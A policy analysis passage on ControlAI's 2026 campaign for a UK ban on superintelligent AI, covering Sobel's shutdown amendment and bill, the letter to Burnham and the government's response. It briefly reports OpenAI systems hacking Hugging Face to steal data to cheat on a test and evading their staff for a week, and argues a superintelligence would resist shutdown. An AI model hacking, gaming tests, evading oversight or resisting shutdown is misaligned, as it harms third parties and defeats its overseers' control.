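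MPs voted on three other proposals that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). One of them, a Liberal Democrat plan for a digital sovereignty strategy, lost by 255 votes to 77 despite support from several parties. NC12 would very probably have lost too. By not pressing it to a vote, Sobel avoided a visible defeat and spared his Labour co-sponsors from having to vote against their own government. He also gave up the chance to find out which signatories would have done so.

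The bill went to the Lords without NC12. Clement-Jones has since proposed a kill-switch amendment there, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports.

### Ben Lake's debates

Ben Lake, another of ControlAI's signatories, wanted a Commons debate devoted to advanced AI. On 26 October 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) announced one for that evening. Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, restrictions on the development of superintelligent AI, and an international agreement to control it.

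*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) then announced a backbench debate for 19 November. The Backbench Business Committee divides the time for such debates among subjects that MPs propose, and the government does not have to act on a motion even if the House passes it.

The October debate probably didn't take place in the Commons chamber. Lake said in November that he was proud to lead "the first ever debate on the regulation of advanced AI" there, and he would be unlikely to say that if he had led one in the chamber three weeks earlier. MPs may have postponed the October debate or held it in Westminster Hall, a second debating room, where the committee had agreed by May to hold a debate on the risks of advanced AI. Lake's claim also needs some qualification, because MPs had discussed shutdown powers in the chamber on 16 June, though only as a small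 part of a debate on cyber security.

Both articles came out before the debates they announced, so they show what Lake wanted but not whether either debate went ahead, how many MPs attended or what the minister replied. By November, Lake was also asking Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation. Andy Burnham had already called the country "uniquely positioned" to broker such cooperation, so a minister could have welcomed that request and still refused to restrict development.

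### Who took part, and at what cost

Signatories started most of this activity, but most of the MPs on ControlAI's list took no part. Sobel and at least five of his co-sponsors (Lake, McDonnell, Leishman, Duncan-Jordan and Swayne) had signed the statement. Mohamed apparently had not, because the list includes nobody elected as an independent. Between six and 11 of the 44 MPs on the list therefore put their names to NC12. At least three quarters did not, although ControlAI had helped write the clause and adding a name does not commit an MP to a vote. Some may have joined the campaign too late or disliked the clause's details.

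The peers risked little by taking part. Clement-Jones and Lake were criticising a government that their parties oppose. The Labour MPs risked more by publicly backing a proposal that ministers had not endorsed. McDonnell, Leishman and Duncan-Jordan had already lost the whip over other issues, so one more disagreement was unlikely to hurt them. Bloore, Niblett and Whitby, who all entered Parliament in 2024, had more to lose, because new MPs depend on their party's leaders for promotion. But none of them had to defy the whips over NC12. Sobel went furthest and brought a bill to ban superintelligence three months later.

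## The UK bill to ban superintelligence and the letter to the prime minister

Sobel announced his bill in July 2026 in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published by PoliticsHome. He cited the recent attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's systems were trying to steal information to help them cheat in a test. Sobel still wanted the shutdown powers he had proposed in March, but argued that they had limits because a system cleverer than the engineers in charge of it would resist shutdown. He therefore planned to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

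Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule. In his speech, reported in the law firm Pinsent Masons' article *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, he told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that the country needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

ControlAI wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI had published the text by 7 September. An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, dates from May 2026 or earlier and has 42 sections. The version Sobel introduced may differ from that draft, but the definition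 of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quotes is the same except for one plural that is now singular.

### A definition based on power

The draft bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities in their work. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

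FLI's definition compares AI with people on cognitive tasks, while the bill's depends on whether the British state could still carry out its functions. Under the bill, an AI that had solved every famous problem in mathematics would be legal as long as it could not also overpower or outwit the authorities. In practice the two definitions overlap considerably, because an AI that outperformed everyone at nearly everything would presumably also be better at hacking and deception.

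Because the definition uses the word "can", a system could qualify based on what it is able to do, even if it had never disobeyed anyone. The ban would also apply to the government, so the army could not build an obedient superintelligence for national defence.

According to ControlAI's summary, Sobel's shutdown amendment had described a system that acts "autonomously" and could "upend international stability". The bill requires neither, so an AI that did enormous harm only when a person told it to might count as a superintelligence.

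Unlike FLI's statement, the draft sets no conditions for lifting the ban, which would last until Parliament repealed it. Sobel presented the bill as a way to carry out a plan he attributed to Geoffrey Irving, who was until recently AISI's chief scientific officer. Irving thinks the best course is not to build superintelligent AI yet, a view that fits FLI's conditional ban better than Sobel's open-ended one.

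### The rules on precursors

To deal with companies that might build a superintelligence by accident, the draft also restricts three kinds of precursor.

| Precursor | What it covers | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from chips designed for AI | Make large suppliers record and report who uses it |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all with little human involvement | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills |
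| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Ban it |

Suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers were, how much each one used and, as far as they knew, what for. They would also have to tell the government if they suspected a customer of breaking the law.

The Home Secretary would write the precautions on models' skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, for example, and avoid rewarding a model for behaviour that improved its hacking. They would also have to watch for other abilities that carry over, as programming does to hacking. Before issuing these rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which dangers they addressed and how each precaution would help. The Home Secretary would then have to review that explanation at least every six months.

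The ban on automated AI research is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement. It covers AI systems that, with "material autonomy", do a substantial part of the work of improving AI, such as choosing hypotheses, running experiments or designing chips. A company could comply by having a person approve the goals, designs and methods before each major stage. The draft doesn't specify how carefully the person must read them, so a hasty approval might well be enough.

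### Offences and penalties

The main offence would be deliberately working to develop a superintelligence, or recklessly ignoring the risk of developing one. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, a formula similar to the one in Britain's Online Safety Act. The court would also have to confiscate the models, code, data and hardware involved, and normally destroy them. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research.

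The main offence is much broader than its name suggests, because one clause counts any activity designed to improve one of the four precursor skills as helping to develop a superintelligence. A developer who deliberately trained a model to be better at autonomous hacking could go to prison for life, even if the model was nowhere near able to overpower the state. Intending the work to be beneficial or following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

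If a skill improved by accident, the court would presume there had been a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have acted differently, but a breach of the official precautions would normally be enough to prove that.

Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models. They could also forbid the company to see or keep the results, presumably so that it couldn't train its next model to pass. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop using a system for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. Employees who took part in an offence would also be liable unless they did not intend it, could not reasonably have known about it and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. The government would have to set up schemes to encourage whistle-blowers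 to come forward and companies to report their own accidents.

The draft has some mistakes that ministers would have to fix. For instance, it makes ignoring the precautions an offence but attaches the fine to the wrong subsection, which is about the Home Secretary's reviews. A court could therefore convict a developer but not impose that fine. Mistakes like this are common in drafts and easy to correct.

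### The duty to seek a global ban

A ban in Britain alone would not stop most frontier AI development. The draft creates no offence for work done wholly abroad, so the leading American companies could continue their work in the United States. The ban would probably affect Google DeepMind most, because its headquarters are in London.

The draft would therefore require the government to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, with inspections and a way to persuade other countries to join. Ministers would have to hold an international meeting at least every six months and report to Parliament on their progress every year. They would also have to plan for a superintelligence appearing in Britain or abroad, and rehearse the plan every six months.

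These duties only require the government to try, since no British law can make the United States or China sign an agreement. Sobel acknowledged in PoliticsHome that the bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement", but thought it would force the government to face the threat. The annual reports might do that, because a minister who had made no progress would have to admit it.

### Would a 2026 model be illegal?

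The OpenAI systems that attacked Hugging Face are a useful test case for the draft. Suppose OpenAI had developed them in London after it became law.

The systems would clearly count as AI under the draft, which defines the term broadly enough to include most software that adapts to its inputs, but they would probably not count as superintelligence. They got past OpenAI's staff, reportedly for a week, but a company's staff are not among the four authorities. A prosecutor might argue that the systems circumvented the police, as any hacker who avoids arrest does in a sense. However, the ability to get round the police would also have to make them capable of serious damage to national security, and stealing files from a startup is not strong evidence of that. English courts also tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and would have good reason to do so when the sentence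 could be life.

Training the systems might still have been a crime. They broke into another company's computers with nobody directing them, so they had the first of the precursor skills. If OpenAI had deliberately trained them to get better at this, it would have committed the main offence, even if it had wanted to help customers find weaknesses in their own networks. If the skill was a side effect of training them to write software, the case would depend on whether OpenAI had followed the precautions and thought seriously about the risk.

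The answer would be similar for most frontier models of 2026. A company could probably keep running the model it had, unless the Home Secretary ordered it to stop. Training a successor in Britain would be much harder, because each generation of general-purpose models has tended to be better at hacking than the last. So the draft could halt a lot of frontier AI development in Britain well before anyone came close to superintelligence.

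### Objections to the definition

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who debated FLI's chair, had predicted that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want. ControlAI's definition mostly avoids this problem, but the draft's rules on skills do not. Security companies want AI that can attack a network by itself so they can find vulnerabilities before criminals do. The draft requires the Home Secretary to keep the precautions in proportion to the risk, which would soften the rules on accidental improvements but would not help a security company that improved its model on purpose.

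The definition would also be hard to apply in court. A prosecutor would have to convince a jury, without a live test, that a system could defeat the army or the government. If it could, the police might already be unable to enforce the law. The rules on precursors address this problem fairly well, because inspectors can measure a model's hacking ability long before the model threatens the state.

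In January, before the bill existed, the technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the Lords that people still disagree about what superintelligence means and whether anyone can achieve it, according to Parallel Parliament. Defining superintelligence by its effect on the state makes the disagreement over its meaning less important, because judges would not need a theory of intelligence. If superintelligence is impossible, banning it would have no effect by itself, but the rules on precursors would still restrict companies.

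### The letter to Burnham

The government declined to back the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, although it was considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, on 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill. According to Stan, they also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing" for that purpose.

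The timing makes this letter better evidence of commitment than the earlier statement, at least for Labour members. Labour MPs who signed the letter were publicly disagreeing with a decision the government had just made, whereas the statement had asked the government to keep a manifesto promise. They still risked little, because nobody had to vote against the whip.

The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others. Fifteen of them, about a fifth, were former ministers, who know how governments work and may find it easier than most backbenchers to get a meeting with a serving minister. But their signatures, like Viscount Camrose's on the statement, don't show what a serving minister would do.

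Some coverage made the demand sound milder than it was. The IBTimes UK headline *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) fits Sobel's March amendment better than his bill, and the article's summary mentions "international safeguards", whereas the letter asked for support for a ban.

### How many accepted the harder demand

By May 2026, 93 MPs and peers had signed ControlAI's milder statement. News reports named too few of the letter's signatories to show exactly how many of the 93 also signed it, and so were willing to move from regulation to a ban.

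Stan names five people. Three of them, Lord Butler, John McDonnell and Lord Goldsmith, had signed the statement. The other two, Baroness Foster and the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin, may be new names, though Foster had already thanked ControlAI and supported a moratorium in the Lords in January.

The totals limit how many people can have signed both the statement and the letter. "More than 70" presumably means fewer than 80. Even if everyone who signed the letter had already signed the statement, at least 14 of the statement's 93 signatories did not sign the letter, and that minimum rises by one for each person who signed only the letter. So at most about 85% of the original group can have accepted the harder demand by signing the letter.

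The number who have definitely gone further than the statement is much lower, at seven of the 93. Butler, McDonnell and Goldsmith signed the letter, and Sobel, who had also signed the statement, sponsored the bill. Lord Fairfax, Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Browne had each argued for some kind of prohibition or moratorium earlier in the year, so they count whether or not they signed the letter.

The true number is probably far above seven. ControlAI published the letter and could already contact everyone who had signed its statement, so most of the letter's signatories were probably existing supporters. If between two thirds and all of them were, between half and 85% of the 93 accepted a ban. This is a guess based on how campaigns usually recruit, but even the lower figure would be a good result for ControlAI. By comparison, at most a quarter of the MPs on its list had signed the shutdown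 amendment.

ControlAI's website names 44 MPs and 44 peers, five fewer than the 93 counted in May. Even with a complete list of the letter's names, up to five people who seemed to be new might therefore have signed the statement without being named on the website.

People who didn't sign the letter may not have opposed a ban. Some may have missed the request, and anyone who had become a minister could not have signed. Others may have wanted only the regulation that the statement asked for. Those who did sign may not have agreed with everything in such a long bill. Under the draft, for example, someone could also be imprisoned for improving a security company's hacking software, which a peer who wants to stop superintelligence might not expect.

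### The second reading that did not happen

Stan reported that the bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but it did not take place that day. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that Friday, and Sobel's is not among them. Sobel most likely moved the reading to a later date, as sponsors can when a bill has no prospect of a debate.

He would have lost little by waiting. Of the 22 bills, 13 belonged to Christopher Chope, a Conservative known for blocking other members' bills. The Commons has about five hours for such bills on a Friday, which is usually enough for only the first few. A single objection can block any of the rest. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records MPs shouting "Object" to bill after bill, including one on the safety of multi-storey car parks. Sixteen months later, on 13 November 2026, a bill with the same title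 as the car park one was 20th in the queue for a second reading.

Sobel's bill had apparently not received a second reading by early December, so MPs had not voted on its contents. It will lapse at the end of the parliamentary session unless the government finds time for it.

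## How the UK government responded, from the promise of binding rules to the G20 plan

No British government has proposed a ban on superintelligence, but Labour promised binding rules for AI developers before it took office. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, quotes the party's 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, committed ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. None of the 40 or so bills announced with it was about AI.

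### Growth first under Starmer

In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford had written. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, linked it to good jobs and better public services in his Commons statement, *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*. Kyle (2025) then wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, describing the plan as a blueprint "to accelerate growth and improve living standards nationwide". He enclosed the new International AI Safety Report with the letter, so the government was aware of the risks.

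Ministers kept postponing the frontier AI bill during 2025 while they considered a broader one that would also deal with copyright. Starmer left office without introducing either bill.

By May 2026 ministers were describing a different policy. When MPs asked how the government was encouraging responsible AI development, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, cited "robust regulation at the point of use", the AI Security Institute (AISI) and an industry of firms that check AI systems, according to Westminster Brief. Lord Leong had described the same approach to peers in January. Regulation at the point of use applies to the organisations that use AI, whereas the manifesto had promised rules for the companies that build the models.

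Supporters of an AI law did not all want the same one, which probably made delay easier. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Lord Holmes called for an AI bill "now", but he wanted it to set general principles for every sector of the economy (Parallel Parliament, 2026), whereas ControlAI's signatories had asked for rules on a few very powerful systems.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 did give ministers a new power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content such as abuse images. Rough found that they had not used it by mid-October. The power seems a poor substitute for the manifesto promise, since a model could be extremely dangerous without producing any illegal images.

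### Burnham's first response

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, with the cost of living, regional devolution and social care as his priorities. The journalist James Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government. Narayan became minister for AI with a seat at Cabinet meetings, based in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

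OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face the same month. In a letter of 4 September headed *AI safety and ARIA governance*, Onwurah asked Narayan what the attack meant for Britain and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, 2026).

Three days later, Narayan made a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026, HCWS314). Narayan told MPs about several incidents over the summer, which OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had reported. In each one, an AI agent left alone with a task for hours or days had done something unexpected. Narayan also cited AISI's tests of hacking ability, in which the length of task that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

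The government's response to the incidents included a new team to handle accidents and attacks involving AI agents, according to Rough. Such a team starts work after something has gone wrong, so it may limit the damage but doesn't restrict what a company can build.

The next day, 8 September, the government declined to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. Ministers had accepted much of the campaign's evidence about what current systems do but rejected the ban it sought.

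Ministers were vaguer about what they would do instead. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation, but had published an article in The Times. He said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That range would literally include a ban, but ministers often use such phrases when they have nothing to announce.

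Lord Goldsmith, who signed both ControlAI's statement and the letter to Burnham of 11 September, asked the government a narrower question that day about what talks it was holding with other countries on regulating superintelligent AI. Lord Wood replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not use the word "superintelligent" or mention any talks about regulation. He restated the policy of regulating AI at the point of use, then described how AISI shares information about models with its foreign counterparts. Britain also chairs an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, whose members include the United States, the EU and France.

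Shared measurements would help inspectors if countries ever agreed on limits. But this evidence suggests that in late September Britain was either not yet negotiating any limits or did not want to say that it was.

### The claim that Britain had already banned it

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan went further at Labour's conference that autumn, claiming that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build one, and that its copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual kind. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

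John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer needs permission to copy protected books, articles and pictures for training. One that copies them without permission can expect the owners to sue, but is unlikely to have committed a crime. One that buys licences or uses its own material complies with copyright law however powerful its model becomes.

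English courts have barely tested even that restriction on AI training. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed Breese to the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A company could likewise avoid the supposed ban by training its superintelligence abroad. Under Narayan's argument, it could then run the finished system in Britain, but Sobel's bill would prohibit that too.

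The lack of data centres is a real but temporary obstacle, which the government's own growth plan aims to remove. Narayan's argument also weakens the case for refusing the bill, because if developing a frontier model in Britain were already illegal, banning superintelligence would cost the country almost nothing in lost investment.

Burnham told the same conference that he would put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and that a new global code would follow. Breese concluded that the government wanted to lead the world on AI safety but couldn't agree how far the rules should go.

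### Byrne's committee asks for powers

On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced a package of measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan presented the government's approach the same day at Imperial College London, in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) calls changes to legislation "tweaks" and also describes the new capacity to respond to incidents.

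Byrne's committee began taking evidence the following day. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior officials. The committee said it was acting after a week of whistleblower testimony, resignations and warnings from security chiefs.

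Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), came out on 18 November. The committee found that Britain has no legal framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. For example, the government has no statutory right to examine a model, companies have no duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a dangerous deployment. Safeguards are also too weak for models whose weights anyone can download, since developers can't recall these models after release.

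The committee's summary is especially critical of voluntary cooperation. AISI can advise a company that a model is unsafe, but it isn't a regulator and can't make the company act or give it access to the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, but the system is still weak because it depends on the company's willingness to cooperate.

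The committee wants new laws to deal with known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. These proposals are close to what ControlAI's signatories had asked for, although the committee's ten gaps do not include the lack of a ban on superintelligence. The committee has a formal role in examining the government and is made up of seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. One member, Chris Bloore, had co-sponsored Sobel's March amendment on emergency shutdown powers. The campaign could plausibly have influenced the committee's work through him, though the ten other members also had a say.

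### The announcement of 30 November

Burnham went much further than Wood or Narayan when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other Commons committees question the prime minister. He asked MPs to treat the session as "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He read aloud parts of a letter he had received the day before, in which AISI said that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models and that AI's abilities might advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

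AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the letter, according to AISI's website (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In a blunter passage, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

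Burnham proposed four guardrails for governments to agree on:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency. According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he will also chair a new AI Cabinet Committee, and AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including those of schools and hospitals.

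The announcement warns of recursive self-improvement, which it calls a "dangerous tipping point", but it does not mention superintelligence, and Burnham does not propose to prohibit anything. His core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", could support a prohibition, since a superintelligence that nobody could control would violate it. But a government that enforced the first guardrail strictly would also have to stop today's models, if AISI's directors are right that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend. Burnham presumably means the guardrail as a goal.

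The third guardrail is the most concrete. Burnham suggested to MPs that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, a detail his office left out of its summary. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company, and asked whether the companies would accept the principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

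A week later the government ruled out the most obvious way to enforce that guardrail at home. Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that he opposed a law requiring independent tests of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, and Reynolds feared that the law would lead them to keep their newest ones out of Britain. He argued that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

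Reynolds' worry is reasonable, because a developer facing an awkward British test could release its model elsewhere first. But it is also an argument against the manifesto promise, since Labour knew in 2024 that most frontier developers were American. If Britain will legislate only alongside other countries, binding rules now depend on an agreement that includes the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus.

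### What the letter's signatories got

In their September letter to Burnham, more than 70 MPs and peers made three requests, as Stan reports. The table compares these, and the request from ControlAI's earlier statement, with the government's position in early December.

| Request | Government's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence | Ministers declined on 8 September and have not changed their answer | Refused |
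| Use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement | Burnham wants a Manchester Compact, based on four guardrails and without a ban | Partly met |
| Build a "coalition of the willing" to tackle the threat | Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries but has announced no coalition | Barely met |
| Binding regulation of the most powerful AI (earlier statement) | Reynolds opposes compulsory testing under British law alone | Refused for now |

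The second result has some value, because a prime minister who began with other priorities now wants AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda. But the four guardrails fall short of the framework Sobel told the Guardian he wanted, in which "superintelligent AI cannot be created", because every G20 government could adopt all of them while its companies kept trying to create it.

The government is therefore more definite about the danger of superintelligence than about how to address it. In January its technology minister pointed to disagreements over superintelligence, but by the end of November the prime minister was warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

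### What changed Burnham's mind

The campaign asked for an international agreement in September, and Burnham proposed one in November. Many other things happened in between.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's systems attack Hugging Face; Burnham takes office; Sobel announces his bill |
| 7 September | Narayan's statement on the summer's incidents |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces the bill and the government declines to support it |
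| About 9 September | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, warning of human extinction |
| 11 September | MPs and peers write to Burnham |
| Late September | Burnham promises to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 |
| 13 October | Former AI company employees give evidence to Byrne's committee |
| 18 November | The committee publishes its report |
| 28 November | Burnham speaks to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
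| 29 November | AISI's directors write to Burnham |
| 30 November | Burnham announces the four guardrails |

Burnham told MPs that his intervention had come from AISI, the AI companies and conversations with other leaders, none of which are campaign groups. But a prime minister has good reasons to prefer to cite such sources, especially when the campaigners want him to support a bill that his government has rejected. His silence about the campaigners is therefore only weak evidence that they had no influence.

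AISI's letter can't have been the original cause either. It arrived the day before the announcement, and a government needs more than a day to design a Cabinet committee and a plan for the G20. Burnham had already spoken to two of the companies by then, and had taken "considerable advice" before addressing the committee. AISI had probably been giving him the same warning for some time, and the letter was a version he could publish.

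ControlAI also had no part in creating AISI. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023, the year before the briefings began, and Burnham credited Sunak with that. FLI's earlier campaign may have a slightly better claim to credit, since Ian Hogarth signed its pause letter before chairing the taskforce that became AISI. But his signature more likely reflected views he already held than produced them.

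The incidents best explain the first part of the government's response. Narayan gave them as the reason for his statement of 7 September, which came before Coxon resigned and before MPs and peers wrote to Burnham. Three days before the statement, Onwurah had also asked about the Hugging Face attack. Sobel's bill was already public, so ministers may have timed the statement to pre-empt it, but they would have had to tell Parliament about the incidents anyway.

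Breese mentions reports of later attacks by AI agents on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. In late November somebody attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham thought the speed of the attack suggested that AI tools had helped. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Those figures give a prime minister a reason to act regardless of ControlAI's campaign.

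However, they explain his interest in cyber defence better than his concern about recursive self-improvement. A criminal who uses AI to break into a government department still controls the AI. AISI and the companies had better evidence on self-improvement than any campaigner could have, because they could see how much research AI was doing inside the laboratories.

The effect of Coxon's resignation is less clear. Breese credits it with making superintelligence a subject of wide public concern, and it came two days before the letter to Burnham. The publicity may have encouraged some MPs and peers to sign, and may have encouraged Burnham to mention AI in his conference speech. But Burnham did not make his larger announcement until almost twelve weeks later, after he had received much more recent evidence, so the resignation seems more likely to have created pressure in September than to have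 triggered the November announcement.

These explanations also overlap. Sobel used the Hugging Face attack to argue for his bill in July, and Narayan used it to justify new measures in September. An event that worries both backbenchers and ministers will move them in the same direction even if neither group influences the other.

### Who had the ministers' attention

lgonza credits ControlAI only with parliamentary results: signatures, two debates in the Lords and the shutdown amendment. The list runs to May 2026 and includes no change in government policy. ControlAI does not appear to have claimed credit for the November announcement. It had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Starmer was prime minister then. Some officials presumably stayed on and remembered the briefing, but Burnham and his political advisers would not have been there.

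The AI industry had far better access to ministers than ControlAI, with at least 530 meetings to ControlAI's one or so, by lgonza's count. According to the official disclosures behind that count, ministers in the technology department held 314 meetings, or nearly five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. Twelve AI organisations also employed lobbying firms, and some employed two or three.

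lgonza acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like, since ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to meet companies that want to build data centres or sell software to the health service. A count of meetings doesn't show what anyone discussed or whether it changed the minister's mind. It does leave out some of the industry's influence, such as meetings with political advisers and informal contacts. Onwurah's September letter gives another example. She complained that Clifford, the investor behind Starmer's growth plan, had taken a lobbying post at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research.

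The disclosures stop at the end of 2025, about seven months before Burnham took office, so they can't show who persuaded him. But they help explain why he heard the companies' opinions directly. He spoke to the heads of two of them in one day and planned to call a third, Sam Altman of OpenAI.

By Burnham's account, people in the industry told him they were also worried about the danger, so their access may not have led the government to ignore it. But the resulting policy suits the companies fairly well. The international principles may take years to agree, and the companies face no new British law compelling them to hand over a model. Lobbying may explain this, but Reynolds' fear of losing access to American models would be enough to explain it.

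The G20 plan is the part of the government's response for which ControlAI can best claim some credit. The letter's signatories asked Burnham to use the presidency in this way, and he promised to do so about two weeks later. But he could easily have had the idea without the letter. The host of the G20 has to choose an agenda, AI was in the news almost every day that September, and Sunak had already won attention abroad by hosting an AI summit. Having more than 70 parliamentarians on record probably made the plan safer to pursue, as the Big Ask's signatures had for David Cameron.

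The campaign probably had little effect on the November announcement. Burnham adopted none of its distinctive demands, and the parts of its programme he did adopt also had other powerful supporters. The government publishes records of ministers' meetings every quarter, some months late. The next few releases should show whether ControlAI met Burnham or Narayan that autumn, and how often the companies did.

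## The campaigns among Canadian and German lawmakers

In Canada and Germany, ControlAI used the same briefings as in Westminster but asked lawmakers to sign a different text, one that supported an international prohibition on superintelligence and not just binding regulation.

Samuel Buteau leads the Canadian campaign. He previously worked on AI safety with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. lgonza reports that by May 2026 one staff member, presumably Buteau, had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or roughly 11 a month. ControlAI counts more than 120 MPs and senators in slightly over nine months, and credits Buteau with meeting 34 in February 2026 alone. The three UK staff each averaged three to four meetings a month, but they also had debates and amendments to work on, so they were not necessarily less productive.

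### What witnesses told the committees

lgonza credits the Canadian briefings with several parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence. They can't have had much to do with starting the two main inquiries in the House of Commons. The ethics committee voted for its AI study on 17 September 2025 and the industry committee voted for its own five days later, when the briefings were only a month or two old. ControlAI more plausibly influenced which witnesses the committees invited.

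Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour appeared before the ethics committee on 1 December 2025 as the heads of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Both also had ties to ControlAI, which Leahy advised and Alfour had helped to found. According to the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), Leahy asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, negotiate an international agreement prohibiting it, and prevent its development in Canada. Lord Fairfax made nearly the same three requests in the House of Lords five weeks later, so both lists probably came from ControlAI.

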